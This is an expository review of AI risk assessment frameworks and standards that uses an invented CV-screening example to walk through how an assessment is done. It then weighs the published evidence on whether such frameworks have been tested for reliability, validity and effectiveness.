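# Methodological gaps in AI risk assessment: how far the frameworks have been tested

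## How an AI risk assessment works and what it would mean to validate one

An AI risk assessment is an organisation's attempt to work out what harm an AI system could cause, how likely and how bad that harm would be, and whether to accept the risk. Companies and public bodies do this before they put a system into use and, if they follow the guidance, keep doing it afterwards. The guidance comes in risk assessment frameworks, which are structured procedures for identifying, analysing and judging an AI system's risks. A framework may come with tools for carrying out parts of the procedure, such as a questionnaire, a checklist or a scoring sheet.

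Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have assessed risk in much this way for decades, and they have long operating records to check their assessments against. AI assessors borrowed the procedure but mostly lack such records. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) write in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* that current approaches often remain theoretical or fit a single domain, and lack thorough empirical validation across different organisations. It isn't obvious what such validation would consist of, because a framework can pass one kind of test and fail another.

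### The general frameworks

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) gives guidelines for managing any type of risk in any organisation. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and has marked it for revision. It is guidance only, so nobody can be certified against it.

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, have since published two standards for AI. ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000 and adds techniques for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles, objectives and process of regular improvement that an organisation maintains for its AI work. An organisation can be certified against this second standard, as Irigoyen and colleagues note. The certificate is evidence that the management system exists,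 but it does not establish that the resulting risk ratings are right.

The main reference in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary, applies to any sector, and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is now revising it, partly because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

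The European Union has made risk management a legal duty. Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 9*, as amended to July 2026), providers of high-risk AI systems must run a documented risk management system throughout the system's life. They must identify, estimate and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were late, so the European Parliament and Council postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I).

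*AI Risk Management* (2026), one of the late standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, would give providers a detailed process to follow. It was still a draft this autumn, and DIN, the German standards institute, took comments on its edition until 11 November.

### One assessment from start to finish

ISO 31000 sets out the risk management process in a fixed order: scope and criteria, identification, analysis, evaluation, and treatment. It uses the term "risk assessment" only for identification, analysis and evaluation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the same order in its study of the most capable general-purpose models, but calls the last stage "mitigation" because "treatment" also covers measures that do not reduce the harm, such as transferring the risk to someone else.

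The following example, including all its figures, is invented to make the stages easier to follow. A retailer in the EU receives 20,000 applications a year for shop and warehouse jobs and builds a system to screen them. The system scores each CV, sends applications above a cut-off to a recruiter, and automatically refuses the rest.

**Scope and criteria.** The team starts by describing what the system is for, who will use it, whom else it affects, and what falls within its boundary. The intended purpose is screening for shop and warehouse jobs. A foreseeable misuse is a manager trying it on applicants for office jobs. The people affected include applicants, recruiters and the shop managers who work with the people hired. The boundary is harder to set, because if the retailer's online advertisements reach mostly young men, the applicant pool is skewed before the system scores anyone. The team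 leaves advertising out, so the later stages will not consider it.

The team also has to settle whose risk it is assessing. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", good or bad, and wrote its guidelines for risks that organisations face. CEN-CENELEC treat risk as the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and exclude the management of risks to the organisation. The retailer's biggest risk may well be a lawsuit under ISO's definition, but under CEN-CENELEC's it is harm to applicants. Two competent teams could therefore produce quite different lists of risks, depending on which document they started from.

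The criteria come next and define how much risk is acceptable. Older industries write them as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and the British nuclear limit, under which a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. No comparable number exists for a screening system. Article 9 requires that remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". CEN-CENELEC would require providers to set objective criteria but would not specify acceptable levels, and NIST's roadmap for its framework lists guidance on reasonable risk tolerances as work still to do. The retailer therefore sets its own limit. It decides that a feature with no bearing on the job may change an applicant's chance of reaching a recruiter by at most 2 percentage points, though another retailer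 could choose 10.

This stage produces a statement of scope and a set of criteria, and the team should write both down before it has any results.

**Identification.** The team now looks for hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. It can draw on published lists of AI risks, records of incidents (events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm), and interviews with experts and affected people. Safety engineers have several techniques for structuring the discussion. In the Structured What-If Technique, a facilitator works through prompt words such as "timing" or "amount", and the group answers "what if" questions about each, such as "What if the applicant spent two years out of work?" or "What if the CV is in two columns?" In a fishbone diagram, the group starts with a bad outcome and traces it back to its possible causes.

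The output is a risk register. The retailer's register has four entries. Ziosi and colleagues say a register should also record the assumptions behind it, the team's methods and each change, because nobody can audit it later without them.

| Hazard | How harm could follow | Control already in place |
|---|---|---|
| A career gap lowers the score | Carers and people who have been ill get refusals they did not deserve | Recruiters can open refused applications |
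| The software garbles unusual CV layouts | Qualified applicants score near zero | None |
| Applicants hide keywords in white text | Weaker candidates take places from stronger ones | None |
| Recruiters treat the score as a verdict | Scoring errors go uncorrected | A line in the training slides |

The right-hand column lists controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. ISO warns in a note to its definition that controls may not always have the effect people assume. For example, the retailer's recruiters can open refused applications, but the team has not checked whether any of them do.

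**Analysis.** For each hazard in the register, the team estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, which together give the level of risk. For the career gap, the team pulls 1,000 past CVs that show no gap, adds a two-year gap to a copy of each, and runs both sets through the system. The system forwards 200 of the originals and 140 of the copies, so the gap lowers an applicant's chance of being forwarded by 6 percentage points. About 3,000 applicants a year have such a gap, so the team estimates that each year a recruiter would have seen 180 more of them (3,000 × 0.06) had their CVs shown no gap.

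Severity takes more judgement. Losing a chance at one shop job is perhaps a moderate harm, but a worse one in a town where the retailer is the main employer. The team may express likelihood and severity in words ("likely, moderate"), in a matrix with one on each axis, or in numbers. Government questionnaires such as Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment convert answers into a level from I to IV. The standards allow any of these forms, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that a numerical score can compress the uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

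The figure of 180 depends on assumptions that don't appear in the arithmetic. The doctored CVs have to resemble those of people who really were out of work, and next year's applicants have to resemble last year's. This is why IEC 31010, the catalogue of assessment techniques that accompanies ISO 31000, calls for an independent review of the analysis and a later comparison of predicted and actual outcomes.

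**Evaluation.** The team compares the level of risk with the criteria. The risk scored six points and the limit is two, so the risk is unacceptable. This comparison is useful only because the team set the limit first. A team that has already seen a score of six can usually find a good reason to set the limit at seven. Article 9 of the EU AI Act likewise calls for testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider defined in advance.

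Judging the system as a whole is harder. Article 9 covers the overall remaining risk as well as the risk from each hazard, and it is not clear how to combine the risk of wrongly refusing a carer with the risk of letting in a candidate who used white text. Some methods take a weighted sum, while others let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether such methods work for the most capable AI models. They leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable, but the retailer decides that it should.

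**Mitigation.** Safety standards put design changes first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because a guard can fail and people may not read the instructions. Article 9 has roughly the same order. The retailer changes the design by removing employment dates from each CV before scoring, then repeats the test. The system now forwards 200 originals and 185 copies, a difference of 1.5 percentage points, or 45 people a year. Recruiters will also reread 200 randomly chosen rejected CVs each month as a guard.

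A fix can create new hazards (without dates, the system cannot tell recent experience from old), so the team repeats the identification and analysis steps before accepting the remaining (residual) risk and launching the system. The assessment has produced a decision, a written record of the reasons for it, and a checkable prediction of 45 people a year.

### Five questions to ask of a framework

Suppose the retailer did all this using a published framework with a forty-item questionnaire and a scoring sheet. A complete file shows that the retailer followed the procedure, but not that the procedure is any good. "Good" could mean at least five things.

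Usability, or how easily the intended people can carry out the framework or tool, is the easiest to test. A researcher could give the questionnaire to personnel managers and engineers at a dozen employers, none of whom helped to write it. The researcher would then watch them work and record how many finish, how long they take, and which items they skip or misread. Asking them afterwards whether they found it helpful would take less effort but give much weaker evidence, since a person can misunderstand an item without realising it.

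A usable tool can still be unreliable, meaning that different assessors, or the same assessor on two occasions, reach different results on the same system. An item such as "Could the system significantly affect individuals?" is quick to answer, but one manager might think of lost wages and tick yes, while another thinks of physical injury and ticks no. To measure reliability, the researcher would give the retailer's documents to ten teams working separately, compare their registers and ratings, and have some of the teams repeat the exercise three months later.

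Raw agreement between teams overstates how reliable the tool is. If two teams each rate 80% of hazards "medium" and 20% "high" at random, they will still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. All ten teams also need the same acceptance criteria. Otherwise, a policy difference between a firm with a 2-point limit and one with a 10-point limit will look like unreliable assessment.

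Assessors can agree perfectly on a score that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the scoring sheet bases its "fairness risk" score on whether the retailer has a bias policy, a responsible officer and complete documentation. Ten teams would arrive at exactly the same score, but it would measure paperwork rather than fairness. Construct validity is whether a score measures the thing it is named after. The researcher can test it here by preparing versions of the screening system that penalise career gaps heavily, slightly or not at all, and having assessors score them without knowing which is which. The fairness risk score should rise with the penalty and stay the same when the only change is a longer policy document.

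The next question is predictive validity, or whether systems rated riskier go on to cause more harm. A risk score can track unfairness in the test files quite accurately and still fail to predict harm, because the applicants change or because most of the harm after launch comes from something outside the test, such as recruiters who look only at an applicant's score. The retailer's monthly rereading of refusals is a start. If the true figure turns out to be 150 people a year, the prediction of 45 was wrong, but that checks only one estimate by one firm. To check the framework, a researcher needs many systems. For example, forty employers could record their ratings before launch, and outside reviewers who don't know the ratings could reread a sample of each employer's refusals for a year. Counting complaints would be a poor substitute because people who get an automatic refusal seldom learn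 the reason.

Low reliability and employers' responses to ratings both make it harder to test whether ratings predict harm. In the standard theory of measurement, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of 0.36 caps the correlation at 0.6 however well chosen the items are. Employers may also act on the ratings. If they add safeguards to every system that scores high, those systems may cause less harm than the rest, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm. The researcher therefore has to record what each employer did in response to its rating, or use only ratings of the risk that remained after mitigation.

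A framework is effective if using it causes better decisions or less harm than not using it. Accurate forecasts don't guarantee this, because a manager can read "high risk" and launch anyway, or the engineers might have caught the problem without the framework. Testing effectiveness therefore requires a comparison group. For example, sixty employers about to introduce screening systems could draw lots, with half using the framework and half carrying on as normal, and reviewers could then count wrongful refusals in both groups. Comparing one retailer before and after it adopts the framework gives much weaker evidence, because the software, the applicants and the job market will all have changed too.

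The questions do not strictly build on one another, though, because a framework could be effective even if its score is worthless. Filling in the questionnaire might prompt a meeting at which an engineer mentions, for the first time, that the system uses employment dates. Harm would then fall for reasons unrelated to the score. Anyone who defends checklists on these grounds is claiming that they are effective, and needs the comparison group to support that claim.

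In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to its future activities and encouraged users to check periodically whether the framework had improved their ability to manage AI risks. The benefits NIST expects for users include better processes, clearer documentation, more awareness and a stronger organisational culture. These are all changes inside the organisation, so an employer could achieve every one of them and still refuse as many carers as before.

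An answer to any of the five questions may hold only in the setting where it was found. External validity is whether a result from one setting holds in others, and it matters for both the system and the framework. For the system, a test on past applications for shop jobs may be a poor guide to how the software treats next year's applicants, let alone applicants for office jobs. Ziosi and colleagues raise the same problem for the most capable models, because it is hard to reproduce the complex, interactive conditions of real use in a test. For the framework, even if sixty retailers did better with the questionnaire than without it, a hospital with different staff and hazards and an existing safety department might gain nothing from it.

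## What the reviews of frameworks found

In the introduction to their overview, Irigoyen and colleagues write that current approaches to AI risk assessment "often remain theoretical or domain-specific", but they cite no source for this and give no count. They describe their review as systematic, but don't say which databases they searched or how they chose papers. The body of the paper covers about ten methods of risk analysis in a sentence or two each, with little on whether anyone has tried them in an organisation. The abstract mentions areas for further research, but the section on future work lists their own plans, such as studying AI models that handle images and AI-generated avatars.

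The claim may still be right, but it needs other evidence. Five reviews published between 2023 and 2025 provide relevant counts or coded data. They cover different literatures and measure different things, so their figures cannot simply be pooled.

### Are the frameworks theoretical or tied to one sector?

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the most direct check in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*. In November 2022 they searched four publishers' databases, Google Scholar and Google for frameworks that offered a fairly concrete way to assess AI risk. They left out academic papers because they wanted frameworks already in use, and ended up with 16. Nine came from government bodies, including Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and an August 2022 version of NIST's framework that predates AI RMF 1.0.

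Eleven of the 16 frameworks apply to any sector. Of the other five, three are for public bodies, one is for systems that affect children, and one is for a planned medical-imaging platform in the British health service. Thirteen of the 16 set out a procedure built around a questionnaire or checklist. The other three, from NIST, Singapore's data protection commission and the engineering association IEEE, offer general guidance.

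The selection explains part of that result, because excluding abstract frameworks and academic papers leaves mostly concrete frameworks from governments, charities and companies. Irigoyen and colleagues wrote mainly about academic proposals, so both descriptions could be accurate for the literature each team considered.

Xia and colleagues found that the general frameworks gave little guidance on adapting them to a particular sector, region or organisation. A hospital and a retailer would get the same questions and have to work out which ones mattered. The procedures also depend heavily on the assessors' judgement, and Xia and colleagues warn that personal biases could distort the results. That worry is reasonable, but they based it on reading the forms and did not compare what different assessors wrote on them.

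Of the 16 frameworks, five specified mitigation measures, seven mentioned them loosely and four left them out. Only two, from the government of New South Wales and the Dutch platform ECP, covered risks that remain after mitigation or that mitigation creates. The other 14 would not have prompted the retailer to consider what it might lose by removing employment dates from CVs.

Xia and colleagues recorded who carries out each assessment, what information it uses and what it produces. They did not record whether anyone had tested each framework, and said only that it was unclear how effective the frameworks were.

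Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, did include academic work. An AI impact assessment is a study of a system's likely effects on people, good and bad, done while there is still time to change the system. In the first half of 2021 the team searched four academic databases. They also checked the top 50 results from each of three search engines, followed up references, and asked 242 organisations active in AI about assessments the team might have missed. They found 181 documents and kept the 38 that gave practical instructions for assessing AI. Sixteen of the 38 came from academic institutions, nine from public bodies and five from companies or industry groups.

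Most of the rejected documents either used AI in some other kind of impact assessment, such as an environmental one, or discussed AI impact assessments without showing how to carry one out. Documents that only discuss the idea would count as theoretical, but the authors don't say how many there were. To check their coding, several team members coded the same two documents as the lead coder. Agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.65 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and the team judged this high enough to divide up the remaining documents.

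Stahl and colleagues report many intended benefits of assessment in the 38 documents, from less biased systems and legal compliance to competitive advantage and public trust. They found that the grading scales, where a document had any, left a lot to the assessor's judgment. They also think the benefits may be impossible to measure, because many would appear only in the long term.

That seems too pessimistic for outcomes that appear within a year or two. Stahl and colleagues themselves describe a 2017 study by Berk of a parole board that began using machine-learning forecasts. Because the board introduced the forecasts gradually, Berk could compare cases decided with and without them to estimate their effect on releases and later arrests. Berk's study measured the effect of an AI system, but a company with many offices could also introduce a risk questionnaire gradually and compare the offices.

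Government backing does not guarantee quality either. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) describe a review by the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, of tools that governments and multilateral bodies publish or promote. The review covers scoring questionnaires from Canada, Dubai and Ghana, testing software from Singapore, and the procedure Chile's procurement agency created for buying AI. It examined whether the measurement methods in these tools suit the job. For example, a government guide might recommend that an agency check a medical system with a fairness measure designed for hiring. Kaye and Dixon call this "off-label" use, after the practice of prescribing a drug for a condition it was not approved for.

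VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* says that 38% of 18 tools, presumably seven (38.9%), included "faulty fixes". A tool could be counted because it lacked the quality checks usual for software, or because it included a method that researchers had shown to be unsuitable outside its original use. Kaye and Dixon's analysis therefore bears on construct validity, but it does not show how often an agency relied on a bad score or whether anyone was harmed. The World Privacy Forum has since tracked how some of the tools are used, including Canada's questionnaire and Chile's bidding template.

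### How many tools have passed any kind of test

The more serious part of the complaint is the lack of validation. The largest count comes from Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for combinations of terms such as "AI risk management" and "responsible AI auditing", took the top 100 papers for each, and had 1,313 after removing duplicates. They also added the tools listed in five earlier reviews. Removing papers on unrelated uses of AI, such as financial auditing, left 416. They kept the 226 tools that offered a concrete method and whose authors made clear who should use them or which stage of an AI system's life they addressed.

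Kuehnert and colleagues found evidence of validation for 82 of the 226 (36.3%). They report finding none for 151 (63.7%), but 82 and 151 add up to 233. The 151 is probably a slip for 144, which is 63.7% of 226.

The 36.3% figure is based on a broad definition of validation. Kuehnert and colleagues counted hypothetical case studies and tests of a tool's code, as well as real-world pilots. A risk questionnaire would count as validated if its author added two pages on how an imaginary retailer might fill it in. A code test can show that a bias calculator adds up correctly, but not whether it changes what a team decides to launch. The findings do not break the 82 validated tools down by type of test, so they do not show how many were piloted in even one organisation.

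Model Cards show the limits of validating a framework with hypothetical cases. A Model Card is a short standard document describing what an AI model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. Its creators intended the format to serve affected communities, among others, and validated it with two hypothetical case studies. Kuehnert and colleagues cite later research that found a problem the case studies had not revealed: the format's emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms that may matter more to those communities.

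In another respect, the figure may be too low. Kuehnert and colleagues marked a tool as validated only if its own documentation mentioned validation, and they acknowledge that other researchers may have tested it later. They defend the rule with the plausible hypothesis that busy organisations are unlikely to look for such studies. Some of the tools without validation were also developed carefully, with expert authors, consultation or a way for users to send feedback.

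The accuracy of the coding is also hard to judge. Two authors first labelled a small subset separately, then divided up the rest. They report agreement of 0.88 for life-cycle stages and 0.82 for roles on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, but give no figure for the validation label, which matters most here. Their table of example validated tools also includes *From ethical AI frameworks to tools*, one of the five literature reviews they had searched for tools. One odd entry does not invalidate the count, but the 36.3% figure is less precise than it looks.

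The tools in the sample are often much narrower than a risk assessment framework. Kuehnert and colleagues chose to study tools instead of frameworks, and many of the entries are software for measuring bias in a dataset or explaining a model's output. Of the 82 validated tools, 78% address the work of developers, 18% that of organisational leaders and 10% that of affected communities. Only two, the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework and Microsoft's fairness checklist, cover every stage from the first idea to monitoring after launch. Most of the others would be of limited help to a retailer deciding whether to launch a screening system.

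In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examine the quality of tests, which is hard to judge from a count. In late 2022 they compiled 243 tools from earlier reviews and a search of a large computing library. They removed 98, including some they could no longer find, 35 that were narrow mathematical techniques, and 17 that were high-level frameworks or principles. From the remaining 145 they chose 27 for variety and closely read 37 publications about them. The sample was not random, so the proportions may not hold for all tools, but it still gives a good picture of what people do when they say they have evaluated one.

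The developers mostly ran small usability studies. Workshops were the most common activity, appearing in nine publications, followed by worked examples and follow-up surveys with seven each. In three publications, the developers reported on their own experience using the tool. Only four of the 37 directly discussed effectiveness. Two of the four claimed to study "initial effectiveness", one by trying a workshop guide in a classroom and the other by running pilot workshops.

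Usability studies can find real faults. In one study, almost half the participants could not correctly explain what a model did when they had only the tool to rely on. But the usual set-up is very different from an organisation's daily work. Evaluators often recruited participants through their own contacts, in some cases from their own company or from computer science courses. Participants tended to work alone, often on widely used public datasets about credit, income or reoffending.

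Much of the difficulty of a risk assessment comes from working with other people. An engineer who finds a bias toolkit easy to use alone in the lab may still fail to persuade a manager to act on the results. Ease of use can also conflict with a tool's purpose, because several of these tools are meant to make people stop and question how they usually work. Berman and colleagues point to one publication that describes this trade-off, in which automation saved users time but might leave them understanding less. They found no evidence that anyone was using seven of the 27 tools.

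Frameworks published this year offer similar kinds of evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for instance, has an interview guide with a part headed "Verifying Effectiveness", in which the researchers ask participants what potential they see for the framework to improve an organisation's practices. An experienced auditor's answer is useful, but it is a forecast and cannot verify that the framework is effective.

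*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) reports a check on construct validity that included a panel of three senior engineering managers, used to establish whether the framework's categories were recognisable from practice. The paper is right to treat the panel only as supporting evidence, since managers could recognise every category on a form and its scores could still be wrong. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) is the most explicit of the three papers about its limits. It states that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations, and it calls for comparative studies of defect rates, incidents and regulatory reviews. The three papers are not a representative sample of the year's work, but they show how limited a framework's first test can still be.

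### Open problems for the most capable models

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and listed the open questions, rather than counting tests. They focus on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) because existing AI standards mainly address systems with narrower purposes. For each question, they classify why it is open and name the people best placed to answer it.

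Developers rely heavily on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the results, and researchers have not agreed on how to keep the tests valid as models improve. Researchers also lack an agreed way to judge how well safeguards work, since many are too new to have a long record of use.

AI companies set limits differently from established risk managers. An aviation regulator limits the probability of a catastrophic failure, whereas a frontier developer usually sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it must add safeguards. Even a clear threshold does not specify who might misuse the model or under what conditions, so readers cannot tell from it how much harm the company has decided to accept.

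The remaining questions concern poor implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but organisations don't do it or do it badly. For example, developers should consider foreseeable misuse under the guidance, but most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. External assessors should be independent, yet the developer often chooses the assessor, pays for the work, sets its scope, and may be able to block publication of bad results.

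Ziosi and colleagues also put the inconsistent use of "marginal risk" in this group. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds over a baseline, and developers choose different baselines. If each company compares its new model with a rival's latest one, every release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

The mix of reasons changes from stage to stage. Ziosi and colleagues list ten open problems in planning, where an organisation sets its scope, objectives and criteria. Five are conflicts with established risk management, five are failures of implementation, and none is a lack of scientific agreement. Of the eleven problems they list in risk analysis, five are a lack of scientific agreement. These counts describe their list better than they describe the field, because they do not claim to be exhaustive and they warn that a short list may mean researchers barely understand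 an area. They also do not cover monitoring, communication and record-keeping as separate topics.

Still, the distinction helps show what a trial could achieve. A randomised trial of a new checklist could show whether it led companies to list more misuse scenarios, but it could not validate a risk score if experts disagreed about which outcome the score should predict. More testing will help with poor implementation fairly quickly, but some of the measurement problems have to be solved before testing can help with them.

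Reviews of frontier companies' published safety policies have similar limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes earlier work that described these policies from work that graded them, such as the AI Safety Index. The gaps it reports from that literature include weak risk governance, unclear thresholds, little consistency between companies, and measurements that may not be valid. A high grade shows that a company has written a thorough policy, but someone must also check whether the company follows it.

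### Where the reviewers agree on gaps

The reviewers' lists of gaps overlap less than one might expect, partly because each team could find only the kind of gap it looked for.

| Gap | Who names it | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Little evidence that tools change decisions or outcomes | Berman and colleagues; Kuehnert and colleagues; Kaye and Dixon | Standards for testing effectiveness, borrowed partly from education research; test methods and results published with the tool |
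| Ratings depend on the assessor's judgement | Xia and colleagues; Stahl and colleagues | More objective techniques (Xia and colleagues) |
| General frameworks are hard to adapt | Xia and colleagues | Frameworks that organisations can extend to their own sector and existing processes |
| Affected people have little part in the tools | Kuehnert and colleagues | A say for them in what counts as effective |
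| Official tools include unsuitable measures | Kaye and Dixon | Documentation, audits and checks for conflicts of interest |
| Tests of models say little about harm in use | Ziosi and colleagues | Ways to combine model tests, usage data and incident reports |

The reviews agree most firmly on effectiveness, although they used different methods. Berman and colleagues read evaluations closely, Kuehnert and colleagues counted them, and Kaye and Dixon examined what governments recommend. Berman and colleagues take education as a model, because teachers also have to choose between programmes whose results vary between schools. The US Department of Education runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews the quality of studies on teaching programmes and publishes the results. Responsible AI has no equivalent, and Berman and colleagues could not find even a central list of evaluations.

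They acknowledge that developers of responsible AI tools are often short of money and staff, and may have to do the evaluation themselves. Software also changes during a study, which makes a controlled experiment harder to run. Schools also change their policies during studies, but education researchers have found ways to cope. When they can't assign people at random, they can compare trends in groups that did and did not adopt a programme.

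The worry that ratings are subjective is widely shared, but no measurements in these reviews support it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) similarly says that the hand-assigned weights in an earlier scoring method make results harder to reproduce across organisations. It proposes rules that a computer can execute, which would give the same score every time for the same answers. Two assessors could still answer differently, and both could get a score that has little to do with the harm the system causes.

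Giving affected people a say, as Kuehnert and colleagues request, would also change what a trial measures. A retailer's directors might call a framework effective if it prevented lawsuits, while applicants would care about wrongful refusals. Researchers who consulted only the directors could report success even if no applicant was better off.

### What unpublished evaluations could change

The reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents. Berman and colleagues left out internal evaluations because someone choosing a tool from outside the company cannot see them. Stahl and colleagues wrote to 242 organisations, but asked for assessment procedures and not for evidence that the procedures worked.

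Companies may well have unpublished evidence about how well their assessments work. Future of Privacy Forum's *Report Exploring Organizations’ Emerging Practices and Challenges Assessing AI Risks* (2025) describes companies increasingly using AI impact assessments, many of them following a similar four-step process. A large company that has put hundreds of systems through one questionnaire could check whether its teams agree and whether the systems they rated high-risk later drew more complaints, but it would have little reason to share the results.

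It is fairly safe to say that few of these tools come with public evidence of working in real organisations. Two teams with different samples reached similar conclusions, even though one defined validation so loosely that its count of validated tools should have been too high. It is unknown how many tools have had a serious test, published or not. The reviews also give no grounds for saying that the frameworks don't work, since an untested checklist may still be a good one.

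The reviews provide even less evidence about testing of the general frameworks. Xia and colleagues examined frameworks like NIST's but did not record tests of them. Kuehnert and colleagues and Berman and colleagues recorded tests but aimed to exclude high-level frameworks, although Kuehnert and colleagues included Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework among their validated examples. The searches by Stahl, Xia and Berman and their colleagues also ended before NIST published AI RMF 1.0 and before ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001. An organisation therefore cannot use the reviews' counts to judge how much testing those documents have had.

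*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) reviews 30 records about employees using their own AI tools at work. It counts a study as engaging with a framework only if the researchers evaluated, applied, compared or operationalised it, and by that rule six of the 30 engaged with NIST's. The topic is narrow, but the rule is better than counting citations, because a paper can cite NIST's framework in its first paragraph and never use it again. Even this rule can overcount tests, since a researcher can apply a framework without checking whether it helped.

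The companies' unpublished results might not make the frameworks look any better. A company that finds its questionnaire useless has less reason to publish than one that finds it successful, so the published evidence could be more favourable than the full evidence. Other companies may have published nothing because they never ran a test, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from companies that withheld their results. A company with good private results could settle the matter for its own framework by publishing how many systems and teams it studied, what it compared them with, and what happened after launch. Until it does, an outside organisation has no more reason to rely on that framework than on an untested one.

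## Listing the risks: whether assessors find the harms that matter

If nobody thinks of a hazard, it never enters the risk register, and the team won't estimate it, set a limit for it or build a safeguard against it. This makes a missed hazard harder to fix than a bad estimate, which the team can correct later.

Assessors list risks in two main ways. They can look them up in a taxonomy, a published list of risks sorted into categories, or they can start from the system and work out how it could cause harm, which safety engineers call hazard analysis.

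### Looking risks up

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free database of the risks named in other people's frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it in *The AI risk repository*. In April 2024 they searched a large index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for general classifications of AI risk. References and early expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts in an order chosen by a machine-learning program, and stopped when they were no longer finding relevant papers, which left 9,343 records unread. Forty-three documents qualified. Experts have since suggested another 122, of which 31 qualified. The database now draws on 74 documents and holds 1,725 risks.

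The team tried to fit every risk into an existing classification and changed the classification where risks didn't fit. They did this twice, producing two schemes. One sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether this happens before or after launch. The other sorts them by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

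The repository is useful for avoiding reliance on any one framework, because its frameworks cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covers 20. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use all 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, which seems sensible.

The 1,725 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository don't show that its list of risks is complete, because the number mostly reflects how the team counted. It listed a broad category ("privacy risks") and a narrower one inside it as separate entries, and counted the same risk again for each framework that mentions it. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version had about 770 entries in August 2024. The list more than doubled in 16 months because the team added 31 frameworks, so its growth doesn't measure an increase in danger.

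The neat fit between the risks and the categories also proves little, since the team adjusted the categories until the risks fitted. The database can include only risks that a framework has named, and some of these appear in few frameworks. Two frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting. The team left out documents that cover only one sector or one type of risk, and documents not written in English. They advise people in narrow fields such as medical diagnostics to consider a specialised list. They say that nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would put a new risk in the same category.

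The retailer would have a different problem. All four hazards in its register fit a subdomain: the career gap comes under unfair discrimination, garbled layouts under lack of robustness, hidden keywords under fraud or security, and recruiters' trust in the score under overreliance. But the subdomains are only topics, so an assessor who reads "unfair discrimination" still has to work out that this system marks people down for two years out of work.

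### Working risks out from the system

Hazard analysis is meant to supply the mechanism. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest methods, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces its use to military technology and the Apollo programme. Engineers split a system into parts, ask how each part could fail, and work out the effects of each failure. Here is a short FMEA of the retailer's screening system as first designed, again with invented details.

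| Part | How it could fail | Effect on applicants | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV reader | Skips the second column of a page | Work experience vanishes and the score drops to near zero | Developers tested it on single-column CVs |
| Scoring model | Marks down a career gap | Carers and people who have been ill get refusals they did not deserve | Past recruiters hired fewer of them |
| Cut-off | Stays the same after a software update changes the scores | Refusals double overnight | Nobody is responsible for the setting |
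| Recruiter's queue | Deletes applications after 30 days | People who passed the screening never hear back | The Christmas rush |

The retailer's register already listed the first two failures but not the other two. A team could easily miss those two in an open discussion, where people tend to talk about the model. Going through the parts in order forces the team to spend some time on the dull ones.

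The career gap fits FMEA less well. If the developers trained the model to predict which applicants past recruiters would have chosen, and those recruiters avoided people with career gaps, then a model that marks down such applicants is working as specified. An FMEA team would list this as a failure only if it had already decided that the model was required to treat applicants fairly.

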